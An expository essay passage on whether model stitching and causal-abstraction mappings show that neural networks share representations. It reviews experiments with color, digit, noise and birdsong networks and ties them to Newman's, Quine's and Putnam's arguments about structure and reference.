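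This procedure doesn't need paired inputs. The receiver never processes x, so it can take a different kind of input from the sender. But the researcher needs a correct answer for each of the sender's inputs, and that answer has to be one of the receiver's possible outputs. If the sender takes photographs of birds and the receiver takes recordings, she needs photographs labeled with species that are among the receiver's outputs. Of the four candidates for a shared object, stitching therefore presupposes the labels.

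### From interchangeable parts to similar information

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether different image networks have equivalent representations. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to measure similarity, stitching networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights or training. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) report in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that such networks lost very little accuracy when stitched, which suggested that all successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations. Bansal and colleagues also argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch.

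In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) state the inference behind this: if two representations can serve similar purposes, they must in some sense encode similar information. But their results made the inference harder to defend. They took 16 small ResNets (a common type of image network, built from blocks of layers) trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other. They expected each layer of a sender to match one or two layers of a receiver. Instead, a sender's layer worked well in almost any receiver layer that came proportionally earlier in its network. Stitches that involved an untrained network mostly failed, so the stitches were not simply too powerful.

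Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The stitch may only have to pass on the image's class, which late layers make easy. Or it may "hack" the receiver by giving it activations that the receiver would never produce itself but that still lead to the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured the distance between the stitch's output and the receiver's own activations. The distances were usually larger than for stitches trained to match those activations, but by less than the researchers had predicted, and they drew no conclusion.

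### Colors, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, looked for networks that use different information and can still be stitched. They put handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on colored backgrounds. They trained one network to name the digit while the colors varied at random, another to name the color while the digits varied at random, and a third on plain patches of color. They then trained and tested the stitches on images in which every digit had its own color, so either cue gave the right answer.

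The table gives accuracies in percent on these images, with the stitch near the beginning of the network:

| Network | On its own | As sender to a digit network | As receiver from a digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Color | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Color patches | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

The color network passed the test with a digit receiver at every other layer tested. The table also undermines the idea that if a stitched network is more accurate than the receiver, the sender must have better representations. By that reasoning, the network trained on color patches and the digit network would each have better representations than the other. Stitching a digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the stitch must contribute to the gain.

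The inference to similar information can still be defended. The color network didn't use the shape of the digits, but its layers may have passed the shape along anyway. If so, it held much the same information as the digit network and differed only in what it used, which is the distinction behind Harding's second condition. This is plausible, because Smith and colleagues found in a follow-up with a small, older type of network that even some untrained senders could be stitched successfully.

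They therefore removed the digits and trained and tested a stitch using only plain patches of color. The receiver was a network that had learned grayscale digits and recognized 99.0 percent of them. The stitched network reached 100 percent at every layer. Next they picked ten random vectors, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and gave these to the stitch in place of a sender's activations. This "clustered noise" also reached full compatibility with a digit receiver.

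The larger experiments used ImageNet and ResNet-50, a bigger network of the same family. The columns show accuracy in percent with the stitch at increasingly late points in the network:

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
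| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

The birdsong network had learned to recognize ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in their songs. It was then run on representations from an ImageNet network, which received photographs from ten ImageNet categories, with each category standing for one species. By this measure, the two networks were compatible only at the final layer.

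The last two rows concern texture and shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had shown that ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, and they created Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which texture no longer predicts the label. A network trained on it has to rely more on shape. The ordinary network could be stitched into the one trained on Stylized ImageNet from the third block onward.

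The reverse stitch failed at every layer when Smith and colleagues compared its accuracy with the ImageNet network's accuracy on ImageNet, a stricter standard than usual. Bansal and colleagues would have compared it with the ImageNet network's very low accuracy on the stylized images, and the stitch would then have succeeded at every layer. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the sender, which itself recognized only 56.18 percent of stylized images.

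### When the stitch learns a different task

In the experiments with color patches, noise and birdsong, the stitch learned a task that the receiver had never learned. A red patch counts as correct when the digit network outputs "0" because the researchers assigned red to 0. The 100 percent therefore measures accuracy at telling ten colors apart, which is easier than reading handwriting, so it is not comparable with the receiver's 99 percent on digits. Likewise, the 100 percent for clustered noise in the ImageNet network measures accuracy at classifying noise, not photographs.

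A defender of stitching could object that these experiments misuse it, since Bansal and colleagues proposed it for networks with the same task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they left that setting, because they could see no other way to rule out that the sender was passing on information about digits. The experiments show that a stitch can succeed when the sender has no information of the kind the receiver learned to use, but the objection is fair because they do not show that stitching gives wrong results in its intended use.

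The experiment with colored digits does stay in the original setting, but the color network may have retained information about shape. Each experiment avoids a weakness of the other. Together, they do not prove that the color network lacked information about shape, but they make it unsafe to infer shared information from a successful stitch, because the stitch could have succeeded without it.

### Why separate clusters are enough

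Smith and colleagues suggest that their stitches succeeded because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, one per class, whatever information had produced the clusters. A small example shows why this could be enough. Suppose a sender with two units puts all red patches near (0, 0), all green patches near (1, 0) and all blue patches near (0, 1). Suppose also that the receiver's average activations for the digits 0, 1 and 2 are (5, 2), (1, 7) and (3, 3). Then the stitch

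S(x₁, x₂) = (5 − 4x₁ − 2x₂, 2 + 5x₁ + x₂)

takes red to the receiver's 0, green to its 1 and blue to its 2. Other stitches would match the colors with the digits in any other order, and Smith and colleagues could even stitch a digit network to itself so that every digit came out as the next one.

An affine map on a D-dimensional space can send up to D + 1 cluster centers to any points we choose, as long as no center is an affine combination of the others, which random centers almost never are. The final layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, more than enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If each cluster is tight enough, the receiver gives the same answer for every point in it. At earlier layers the stitch applies the same map at every position in the grid, so it can't move the centers as freely. This may be why the noise failed at the first two blocks, though Smith and colleagues think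 longer training might have helped.

They also tested the diagnosis by spreading the noise out. When they doubled the radius of the clusters, accuracy at one layer of a digit network fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent. This fits the diagnosis, but the drop is small and comes from a single layer. The better evidence is that stitching worked with noise at all, since the noise contained nothing useful except its separate clusters.

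A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map that exists. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching is not a reliable measure in either direction. But Balogh and Jelasity think that if even a stitch trained on the task cannot make the receiver work, the failure is evidence that the networks are functionally different. That seems right for a simple stitch trained with some care, though in the Stylized example the obstacle may just have been a weak sender.

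### Matching activations instead of answers

One remedy is to train the stitch on something other than correct answers. In direct matching, the researcher gives the same input to both networks and chooses the stitch that minimizes the average of

‖ S( A_early(x) ) − B_early(x) ‖

Direct matching fits a regression from one network's activations to the other's, then runs the receiving network on the result. Fitting the stitch this way requires paired inputs instead of labels, so it replaces one shared object with another. The trick with the color patches would almost certainly fail here, because the target for a red patch would be whatever activations that patch causes in the digit network, and there is no reason to expect those activations to produce "0".

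Balogh and Jelasity tested both kinds of stitch on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten of them ResNets and ten vision transformers (image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches). A sensible measure should find that each layer is more similar to itself than to any other layer of its network. Ideally it should also match each layer with the corresponding one in a network that differs only in its starting weights. The table shows how often each measure did so, in percent:

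| Measure | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other network | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.75 | 35.28 | 24.17 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 66.39 | 100 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 92.50 | 100 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 96.11 | 100 | 34.81 |

Stitches trained on the task often gave a layer a higher similarity score with some other layer than with itself. Their training started from the direct match, which passes this test, so training must have moved them away from that match. Direct matching did much better with ResNets. With transformers, it had trouble finding the corresponding layer in another network. Direct matching by accuracy did little better than guessing among twelve layers, which is right about 8 percent of the time. Matching by distance did about three times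 as well as guessing but was still usually wrong.

To find out what had gone wrong, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize activations that a given layer would not normally produce. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of the task-trained stitches from the receiver's own activations, often perfectly, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. This is good evidence for the hacking that Hernandez and colleagues had suspected. When direct matching gave a high similarity, the detectors classified the output of its stitches as normal.

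Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalizes errors in every direction of the activation space, including directions that don't affect the receiver's answer. Hernandez and colleagues tried stitches of this kind and could not get high accuracy from them, even with much longer training.

### Stitching in both directions

A network that distinguishes a hundred species of birds can probably be stitched into one that only separates owls from other birds. The reverse will fail if the task is to name the species. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* therefore requires a stitch each way. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two networks' representations and Y the label. They are functionally similar for that task when

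I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

so that neither contains information about the label that the other lacks. The paper proves that a perfect stitch from the first network to the second exists exactly when the first of these terms is zero. The proof assumes that the late part of the receiver makes the best possible use of its activations, and that the stitch may be any function at all.

Real stitches are more limited, so the paper also works with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. Here the family consists of the receiver's late part, either alone or with one of the allowed stitches in front of it. The usable information about Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁ is then

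max( 0, best stitched loss − receiver's own loss )

where the loss is the cross-entropy. If the receiver's loss is 0.10 and the best stitch achieves 0.35, the receiver's activations provide 0.25 units of usable information that the sender's don't. A researcher who trains a stitch to reduce its loss is thus already estimating this quantity.

The result depends on which stitches are allowed, which helps explain the pattern Hernandez and colleagues found. If any function could be a stitch, an early layer could always feed a later layer of the same network, because the layers in between could serve as the stitch. An affine stitch can't compute what those layers compute, but a stitch from a late layer to an early one only has to convey which of ten classes the image belongs to.

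The paper compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. It also shows that similarity depends on how detailed the task is. CIFAR-100 sorts photographs into 100 classes within 20 broader groups, and layers were almost always at least as similar when the task was to identify the group as when it was to identify the class. The strictest task would be to reconstruct the input, and layers that are similar for that task are similar for every task that depends only on the input.

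Similar geometry also makes stitching easier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity CKA measures, bounds the error after stitching. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found many layers that could be stitched well even though the best map between them reproduced the activations poorly.

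If stitching must work in both directions, the networks must share a task and also have the same information about the labels, wherever in the input they got it. Smith and colleagues' color and digit networks pass, at 99.9 percent in one direction and 100 percent in the other. By this definition they should pass, because color and shape carry exactly the same information about the label in those images.

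### Inputs that look the same to the sender

Usually, to discover that one network relies on the wolf and another on the snow, a researcher has to suspect the snow and find photographs without it. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate revealing inputs automatically:

1. Take a training image x and run the sender on it up to the cut.
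2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x.
3. Run the receiver on the new image and train the stitch to reproduce its response.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

The sender responds to the new image as it would to x. If the receiver does too, the stitch learns what it would have learned from x; otherwise, it learns the wrong response and does badly on the test. For example, if the sender relies on the wolf and the receiver on the snow, an image that activates the sender's wolf unit may not contain snow, so the receiver will often respond to it as it would to a dog on grass.

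In step 3, the stitch can be trained to match the receiver's final output, its activations at the cut, or its activations at the cut and every later hidden layer. It cannot be trained on labels alone, because training would then not use the receiver's response to the new image.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as the receiver. One sender had been trained on photographs with added colored pixels that gave away the class, and it performed barely better than chance on photographs without them. Normal stitching on photographs with the pixels still made it appear highly similar to the receiver in the later layers, even with direct matching. With the generated images, its similarity quickly fell to chance level, while senders whose training was closer to the receiver's lost less similarity.

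Another experiment showed that a stitch can pick up a cue that neither network has learned. The sender was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, and the researchers trained the stitch on photographs with the telltale pixels. The combined network came to depend on these pixels with normal stitching, but much less, and often hardly at all, when the researchers used generated images.

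Besides a shared task, the method requires that differences the sender ignores should not matter to the receiver. The receiver must also be able to take the sender's inputs, so the method couldn't compare an image network with a text network. The generated images may also reveal little about how networks treat real ones. They start as noise and need not look like any photograph, and ordinary networks are known to ignore odd and varied things. Two networks could disagree about such images and still rely on the same features in photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against.

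### Swapping part of a representation

A normal stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations at the cut. Model Alignment Search, which Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, proposes, replaces only the part that matters for behavior. It learns a rotation and a change of scale for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that gather the relevant information into the first few coordinates. If h_A and h_B are activation vectors of the same length from two runs, one in each network, the swap gives network B the new vector

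Q_B⁻¹ ( D Q_A h_A + (I − D) Q_B h_B )

where D keeps those first coordinates and sets the others to zero. Everything else in B stays as it was. The method also swaps from B to A, and between two runs of the same network, and Grant reports the result for the worst direction.

In most of Grant's experiments, a small network reads a series of symbols and then has to produce the same number of responses. If network A has counted seven symbols and network B four, a successful swap makes B produce seven responses.

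For recurrent networks on this task, swaps worked well with as few as four coordinates. An ordinary stitch was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix, whose outputs span only two dimensions. Grant explains that a stitch needs only one adequate vector for each behavior and doesn't have to reproduce the normal variation in the receiver's activations. It may also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's behavior.

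Swaps between recurrent networks and transformers had little success, as Grant expected, because the transformers recompute the count at every step instead of storing it. CKA and RSA did not reveal this difference. Grant also compared recurrent networks whose tasks treated the count differently, for example by rounding it to a multiple of three. Each network stored a number that could be swapped between its own runs, but swaps between networks with different tasks worked less well. These networks seem to encode numbers differently, or at least in ways that rotation and scaling cannot match.

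To train or judge a swap, the researcher has to know what the receiving network should do afterwards. If she is studying a particular quantity, such as the count, she must also know its value in each run of both networks. The method then relies on a variable she has defined for both networks, in addition to the shared task, and tests whether the networks store that variable in interchangeable form.

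Stitching might fail to distinguish a network that learned colors from one that learned digits. Suppose the colors form ten equally spaced clusters around the origin in one network, and the digits do the same in the other. A rotation and a change of scale can then place any color on any digit. If they place red on 0, the digit network would answer "0" when given red's transformed coordinates.

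## Mappings that succeed without sameness of meaning

If a rotation can place any color on any digit, a mapping between a color network and a digit network can work perfectly even though red is paired with 0 only because a researcher chose that pairing. Philosophers have found two forms of the same problem in theories and languages. The first is triviality, where a match in structure may be so easy to get that it is uninformative. Even a genuine match may not determine which elements correspond, which is the problem of permutation.

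### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be hardly any knowledge, because any collection of things can have any structure as long as it contains the right number of things.

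Suppose Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cara's mother. We can give a spoon, a cloud and a teapot the same structure by defining a relation that holds only from the spoon to the cloud and from the cloud to the teapot. In logic a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so this counts as a relation just as motherhood does. So someone who knows only that three things stand in some relation with this pattern knows only that there are three things. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

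One might answer that only real or important relations, such as motherhood, should count. Newman had considered this and replied that to tell which relations are important, we would have to know something about them besides their structure, which Russell had said we could not.

The same thing can happen with networks. Suppose network A is an ordinary image classifier and network B gives each of 1,000 photographs its own random vector. If we call two of B's vectors "close" whenever A's vectors for the same two photographs are close, B has exactly A's pattern of closeness. A researcher who allows any mapping at all has the same problem, because a lookup table can match each of A's vectors to B's vector for the same photograph. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by fixing what counts as close in advance. It uses the actual distances between B's vectors, which would not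 match A's.

### Quine and Putnam on reference

Quine's proxy functions, which he described in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), don't need an invented relation. A proxy function replaces each object that a language talks about with another object, and never uses the same replacement twice. We then reinterpret the predicates to compensate. Take a world that contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a teapot called Spout:

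| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the teapot |
| "Spout" | the teapot | the dog |
| "is a dog" | true of the dog only | true of the cat only |
| "chases" | holds from the dog to the cat | holds from the cat to the teapot |

"Rex chases Tom" is true on both interpretations, and "Tom is a dog" is false on both. In general, if f is the proxy function, a name that referred to a now refers to f(a), and a predicate is now true of f(x) exactly when it used to be true of x. Every sentence keeps its truth value. This includes sentences about "everything" or "something", because each object in the new interpretation replaces exactly one object in the old.

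Quine's favorite example replaces each physical object with the rest of the universe, so that "Rex" refers to everything except Rex. Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), extended the argument from the actual world to possible ones. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that it is about cherries and trees but is true in the same possible situations. He concluded that even knowing which sentences are true in each possible situation would not determine what their words refer to.

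A network allows the same maneuver. Let h be an activation vector and W the weights that the next layer applies to it. For any invertible matrix B,

Wh = (WB⁻¹)(Bh)

If we replace every vector h with Bh and the weights W with WB⁻¹, the network gives the same answers, so no one could detect the change from the answers alone. B could even swap the clusters for 0 and 1, so that an image of a 0 produces the activations that an image of a 1 used to produce.

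### A digit network that reads 0 as 1

Smith and colleagues tried something similar with a real network. They stitched a network trained on grayscale handwritten digits to itself, using the same images but moving every label up by one, so that a 0 counted as a 1 and a 9 as a 0.

When the cut came late in the network, the stitched version labeled each digit as the next one about as accurately as the uncut network labeled it correctly. It was somewhat less accurate when the cut came early. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network trained on plain patches of color, and the shift sometimes worked perfectly even at the earliest cut. They also tried every possible shift on one of the digit networks and got much the same result for each.

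The two halves of a single network share their inputs, task, training data and whatever the data depict. We also know the right mapping between them, because passing every vector on unchanged restores the original network. The shifted stitch is also linear, like this identity map, and in the later layers it is about as accurate on new images when scored against its own labels. The only reason to prefer one over the other is the researcher's choice of training labels. So even when two networks share all of this, a successful stitch does not show that the representation of 0 in one maps to the representation of 0 in the other.

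Putnam's case differs in that his reinterpretation leaves every sentence true, whereas the shifted network calls a 0 "1", an error that anyone who can read digits will notice. To hide it, someone would have to rename the outputs as well, so that "1" counts as the answer "0". When researchers stitched an image network into a birdsong network, they had to choose the output names themselves, and no choice would have been wrong.

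The losses at early cuts suggest that the network's structure rules out some permutations. Smith and colleagues suspect that the digits form very different kinds of clusters in the early layers, though they did not investigate this. In the final layer, an affine map can generally put the ten digits in any order.

Direct matching would not confuse the digits, because the identity map fits perfectly when each image is paired with itself, and the shift does not. But direct matching needs paired inputs, so it can't be used for photographs and birdsong.

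### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

Triviality arises in practice too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The mapping goes from a network to the variables of an algorithm instead of to another network. It still matters for comparing networks, because two networks that map to the same algorithm seem to have that algorithm in common.

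One of their tasks is hierarchical equality. The network receives four items, each a list of four numbers. It should answer "true" if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. To find out whether a network works this way, a researcher makes the same change in the algorithm and in the network:

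1. Choose a base input, such as (p, p, q, r). Only the left pair is equal, so the answer is "false".
2. Choose a source input, such as (s, t, u, u), in which the left pair is unequal.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base input's result for the left pair with the source input's result. Now neither pair counts as equal, and the answer becomes "true".
4. In the network, make the corresponding replacement at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish.

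The last step needs a mapping φ that rewrites the layer's activation vector as a new list of coordinates and that we can reverse. The researcher sets aside some of these coordinates for the left pair's result. If D keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, the network continues from the vector

h′ = φ⁻¹( D φ(h_source) + (I − D) φ(h_base) )

Grant's swaps between two networks have the same form. Intervention accuracy is how often, on held-out inputs, the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after such a change. On a true-or-false task, guessing scores about 50 percent.

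### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, there is always one that makes intervention accuracy perfect, whatever the network and whatever the algorithm. They make five assumptions:

- The inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as sentences and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every possible output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some activation vector there leads to it.
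- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task. Since the algorithm must solve it too, the two give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs φ like a lookup table. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so φ can have coordinates that each identify the whole activation vector alone. A single coordinate then contains everything about the input, including whether its left pair is equal. When an intervention combines coordinates from two different inputs, no ordinary input produces that combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation vector. The proof maps it to one from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Such a vector exists because every output is reachable.

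This is very close to Newman's objection, which required only the right number of objects. The proof requires only that inputs remain distinct and that there are enough spare vectors. The algorithm's variables correspond to something in the network because φ may define whatever the correspondence requires.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct, if we ignore limited numerical precision. They also gave 1.28 million random inputs to a network trained on hierarchical equality, and no two of them produced the same activations. Some language models may be unable to output certain words in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare.

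The theorem does not show that anyone could find φ by training it on examples. Sutter and colleagues compare the proof to extreme overfitting.

### Algorithms in networks that have learned nothing

They therefore tried to train such maps, using a small reversible neural network as φ. On a network that had learned hierarchical equality almost perfectly, this flexible φ matched the algorithm nearly perfectly at all three layers. When φ could only be a rotation, accuracy dropped substantially at the third layer. A researcher who used only rotations would have concluded that the results for the two pairs were easier to find in the early layers, a difference that did not appear with the flexible φ.

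They also tried networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most flexible φ reached an intervention accuracy of over 80 percent on hierarchical equality. It is hard to believe that an untrained network checks two pairs for equality and compares the results.

The other main task was indirect object identification. A language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should predict "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If an intervention changes this variable, the answer should change to the other name. Sutter and colleagues used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones ever learned the task. Yet models of all four sizes reached an intervention accuracy of 100 percent with random weights,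 and the two smallest did worse after training.

The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a network with random weights does not solve the task, so the experiments are separate evidence. Much of the success presumably came from what φ learned in training. It had a million training examples with correct answers, and the activations of even a random network preserve most of the information in a sentence. φ could therefore learn to recover the order of the names and to find vectors that push the later layers toward the correct name.

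Training did not always find a suitable φ. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first item and leaves everything else to the final step. Intervention accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, although the activations clearly preserved the item. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training examples from 1.28 million to 1,000, the flexible φ scored over 99 percent on those examples because it could memorize that many, though not the full set.

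### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid triviality is to allow only linear maps. This achieves nothing when there are few inputs, as with the three photographs that gave perfect canonical correlations under every pairing, but it helps a great deal when there are many. In the largest Pythia model, intervention accuracy with rotations rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and came close to 100 percent only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they cannot say exactly why it should count in favor of rotations. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

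A more direct test uses networks whose algorithm is known. Let P, Q and R each say whether one of three pairs is equal. There are two ways to compute the same answer:

- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

The first algorithm has "P and Q" and "Q and R" as intermediate results, and the second has Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first algorithm and another to follow the second. Rotations gave almost perfect intervention accuracy when each network was paired with the algorithm it was trained to follow. With the other algorithm, accuracy was about 75 percent for the first network and about 65 percent for the second. With the flexible φ, both networks matched both algorithms almost equally well.

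Rotations thus identified the right algorithm, and more flexible maps did not. But the training had forced each network to store each intermediate result in a separate group of units. The networks therefore already satisfied the assumption behind rotations, that networks keep different information in separate linear subspaces.

The assumption that networks encode information linearly may be false for ordinary networks. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a non-linear form. A researcher who allows only linear maps between two networks assumes that both encode whatever they share in the same linear way. In Newman's terms, she is treating certain relations as important, such as one vector lying halfway between two others. This is a reasonable answer to Newman, but the success of her maps doesn't prove that she chose the right relations.

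Allowing only linear maps does nothing about permutation, since the stitch that turned 0 into 1 was linear.

### Preferring simple maps

A researcher can measure how complex a map must be to succeed, rather than ruling out complex maps. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer φ was almost perfect at every stage of training, including the start. Versions with one or two layers became perfect only later, and rotations came close only at the end. The simplest successful map therefore became simpler as the model learned the task, which is more informative than the existence of some successful map.

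Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, which is the dilemma in their title. They point out that researchers who used probes argued for years about the same trade-off without settling it. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to address that trade-off.

Simplicity also doesn't reliably favor networks that use the same information. Smith and colleagues stitched a color network into a digit network and into itself while penalizing the sum of the absolute sizes of the stitch's weights. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, over six places to cut:

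| Strength of penalty | Color network to digit network | Color network to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.90 to 100 | 100 at every cut |
| 0.1 | 59.96 to 99.92 | 23.07 to 98.74 |
| 1 | 9.74 to 96.66 | 10.28 to 86.72 |

Even the weakest penalty outweighed the rest of the training objective, but it hardly affected either stitch. The stronger penalties damaged both. At the middle setting, the color network worked better when stitched to the digit network than to itself at four of the six cuts.

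A preference for simplicity could still help rule out mappings that permute the digits. When the two halves come from the same network, passing each vector on unchanged is simpler than shifting every digit by one. But two networks with different starting weights have no identity map between them, since their units don't correspond. Simplicity also depends on the coordinates. If we rotate one network's activation space and adjust the stitch to compensate, the sum of the absolute values of the stitch's weights will usually change, though the stitched network computes the same function. A researcher who trusts that sum as a measure of simplicity has to assume that the axes of both networks are meaningful, which the mapping itself does not establish.

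### Success on new inputs

A lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't contain, so one might require a map to work on new inputs. The maps of Sutter and colleagues already met the usual form of this requirement, since the 100 percent result for random Pythia models comes from sentences not used to train φ.

Those sentences contained familiar names, however. In a further experiment on the largest model, Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing. Even the flexible φ now failed for the network with random weights, but it remained perfect for the trained network, where rotations still did reasonably well. The stricter test therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one. Held-out inputs did not distinguish the two algorithms for P, Q and R, since the flexible φ passed with both.

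The result depends on what counts as new. New sentences were too easy a test, but new names were hard enough to make a difference. Sentences about three people, or in another language, would be harder still. By choosing among these tests, the researcher decides how far the supposed common element should extend. To claim that two networks share a way of tracking who gave what to whom, she has to say which sentences are about that, and so she relies on a data distribution or range of situations that both networks are supposed to cover.

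New examples of the same digits don't rule out a permutation either. A new handwritten 0 falls into the same cluster as the old ones, and the shifted stitch treats it the same way. A more revealing test would leave out one digit, fit the map on the other nine, and check where it sends the tenth. If the two networks arrange the digits alike, a map that preserves the arrangement has some chance of sending the tenth to the right place, while an arbitrary pairing has very little. But a symmetrical arrangement would still allow more than one answer.

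### Counting only what the network uses

The relation that made random vectors "close" was also defective because nothing in network B responded to it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea argues that a match between internal states and the world matters for content only if the system exploits it. To exploit it, the system's processing has to be sensitive to the relation among its states, and the corresponding relation in the world has to matter for the task. Iwan Williams similarly argues that a structural correspondence between a language model and the world is not enough for representation, but could be if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success.

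Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use interventions to say what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. An older proposal was that the system's states need only map onto the computation's states, so that one sequence follows the other. Critics argued that far too many systems would then carry out far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues require a translation τ of states and a translation ω of interventions, such that

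τ( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )

where L is the system, H is the computation and i is an intervention on L. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the system and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then run the computation.

This is stricter than a correlation, but it still permits a lot. Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one redescription of a model's variables satisfies it, and give an example much like the hierarchical equality task, with inputs of 0 and 1. One circuit computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the results. Another computes the result for the left pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to its output. It never computes the right pair's result separately, yet we can recover it:

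| Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Final answer | Left result same as answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is identical to the second. If we redescribe the second circuit with this new variable, we get the first. However, setting the right pair's result to 1 is a simple change in the first circuit, while in the second it means rewiring the answer to copy the left pair's result. Whether the circuits count as the same depends on whether we accept such rewiring as an intervention.

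A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of the computation to have its own separate group of variables in the system. This excludes the redescription above, because the recovered variable depends on the left pair's result, which the circuit already uses for another variable. A small network of Geiger and colleagues meets the requirement. Two of its units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the left pair is equal, and exactly one is positive if it isn't, so the result for the left pair corresponds to these two units and no others.

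But the networks researchers study rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore apply φ first and then look for separate groups among the new coordinates. If φ is flexible enough, the triviality returns. Geiger and colleagues note that looser limits on the mapping may also allow too many claims about what a system represents. They suggest examining the question in relation to generalization and prediction.

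An intervention that changes the output as predicted therefore doesn't prove that the network normally uses the variable. With a flexible φ, the intervention may insert a vector that the network would never produce by itself, as a stitching layer can also do to the network that receives its output. A stricter requirement is that the network's use of the variable explain its success. This excludes the random Pythia models, which have no success to explain. It is less help in choosing between the two algorithms for P, Q and R, because the network succeeds and both algorithms predict all of its ordinary answers. Researchers could check whether the vectors an intervention produces resemble the network's normal activations, but this would be only partial evidence.

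The requirement also blocks the shift from 0 to 1. In the uncut network, images of 1s cause the state that leads to the answer "1", and that answer is correct. Images of 0s cause a different state, for which a different answer is correct, so a map that pairs the two states does not preserve their use. But this argument compares the states by the images that cause them and the answers that count as correct. For two separate networks, that comparison assumes shared labels or shared things in the world. It does not help with an image network and a birdsong network, because every possible pairing joins states with different causes and different correct answers.

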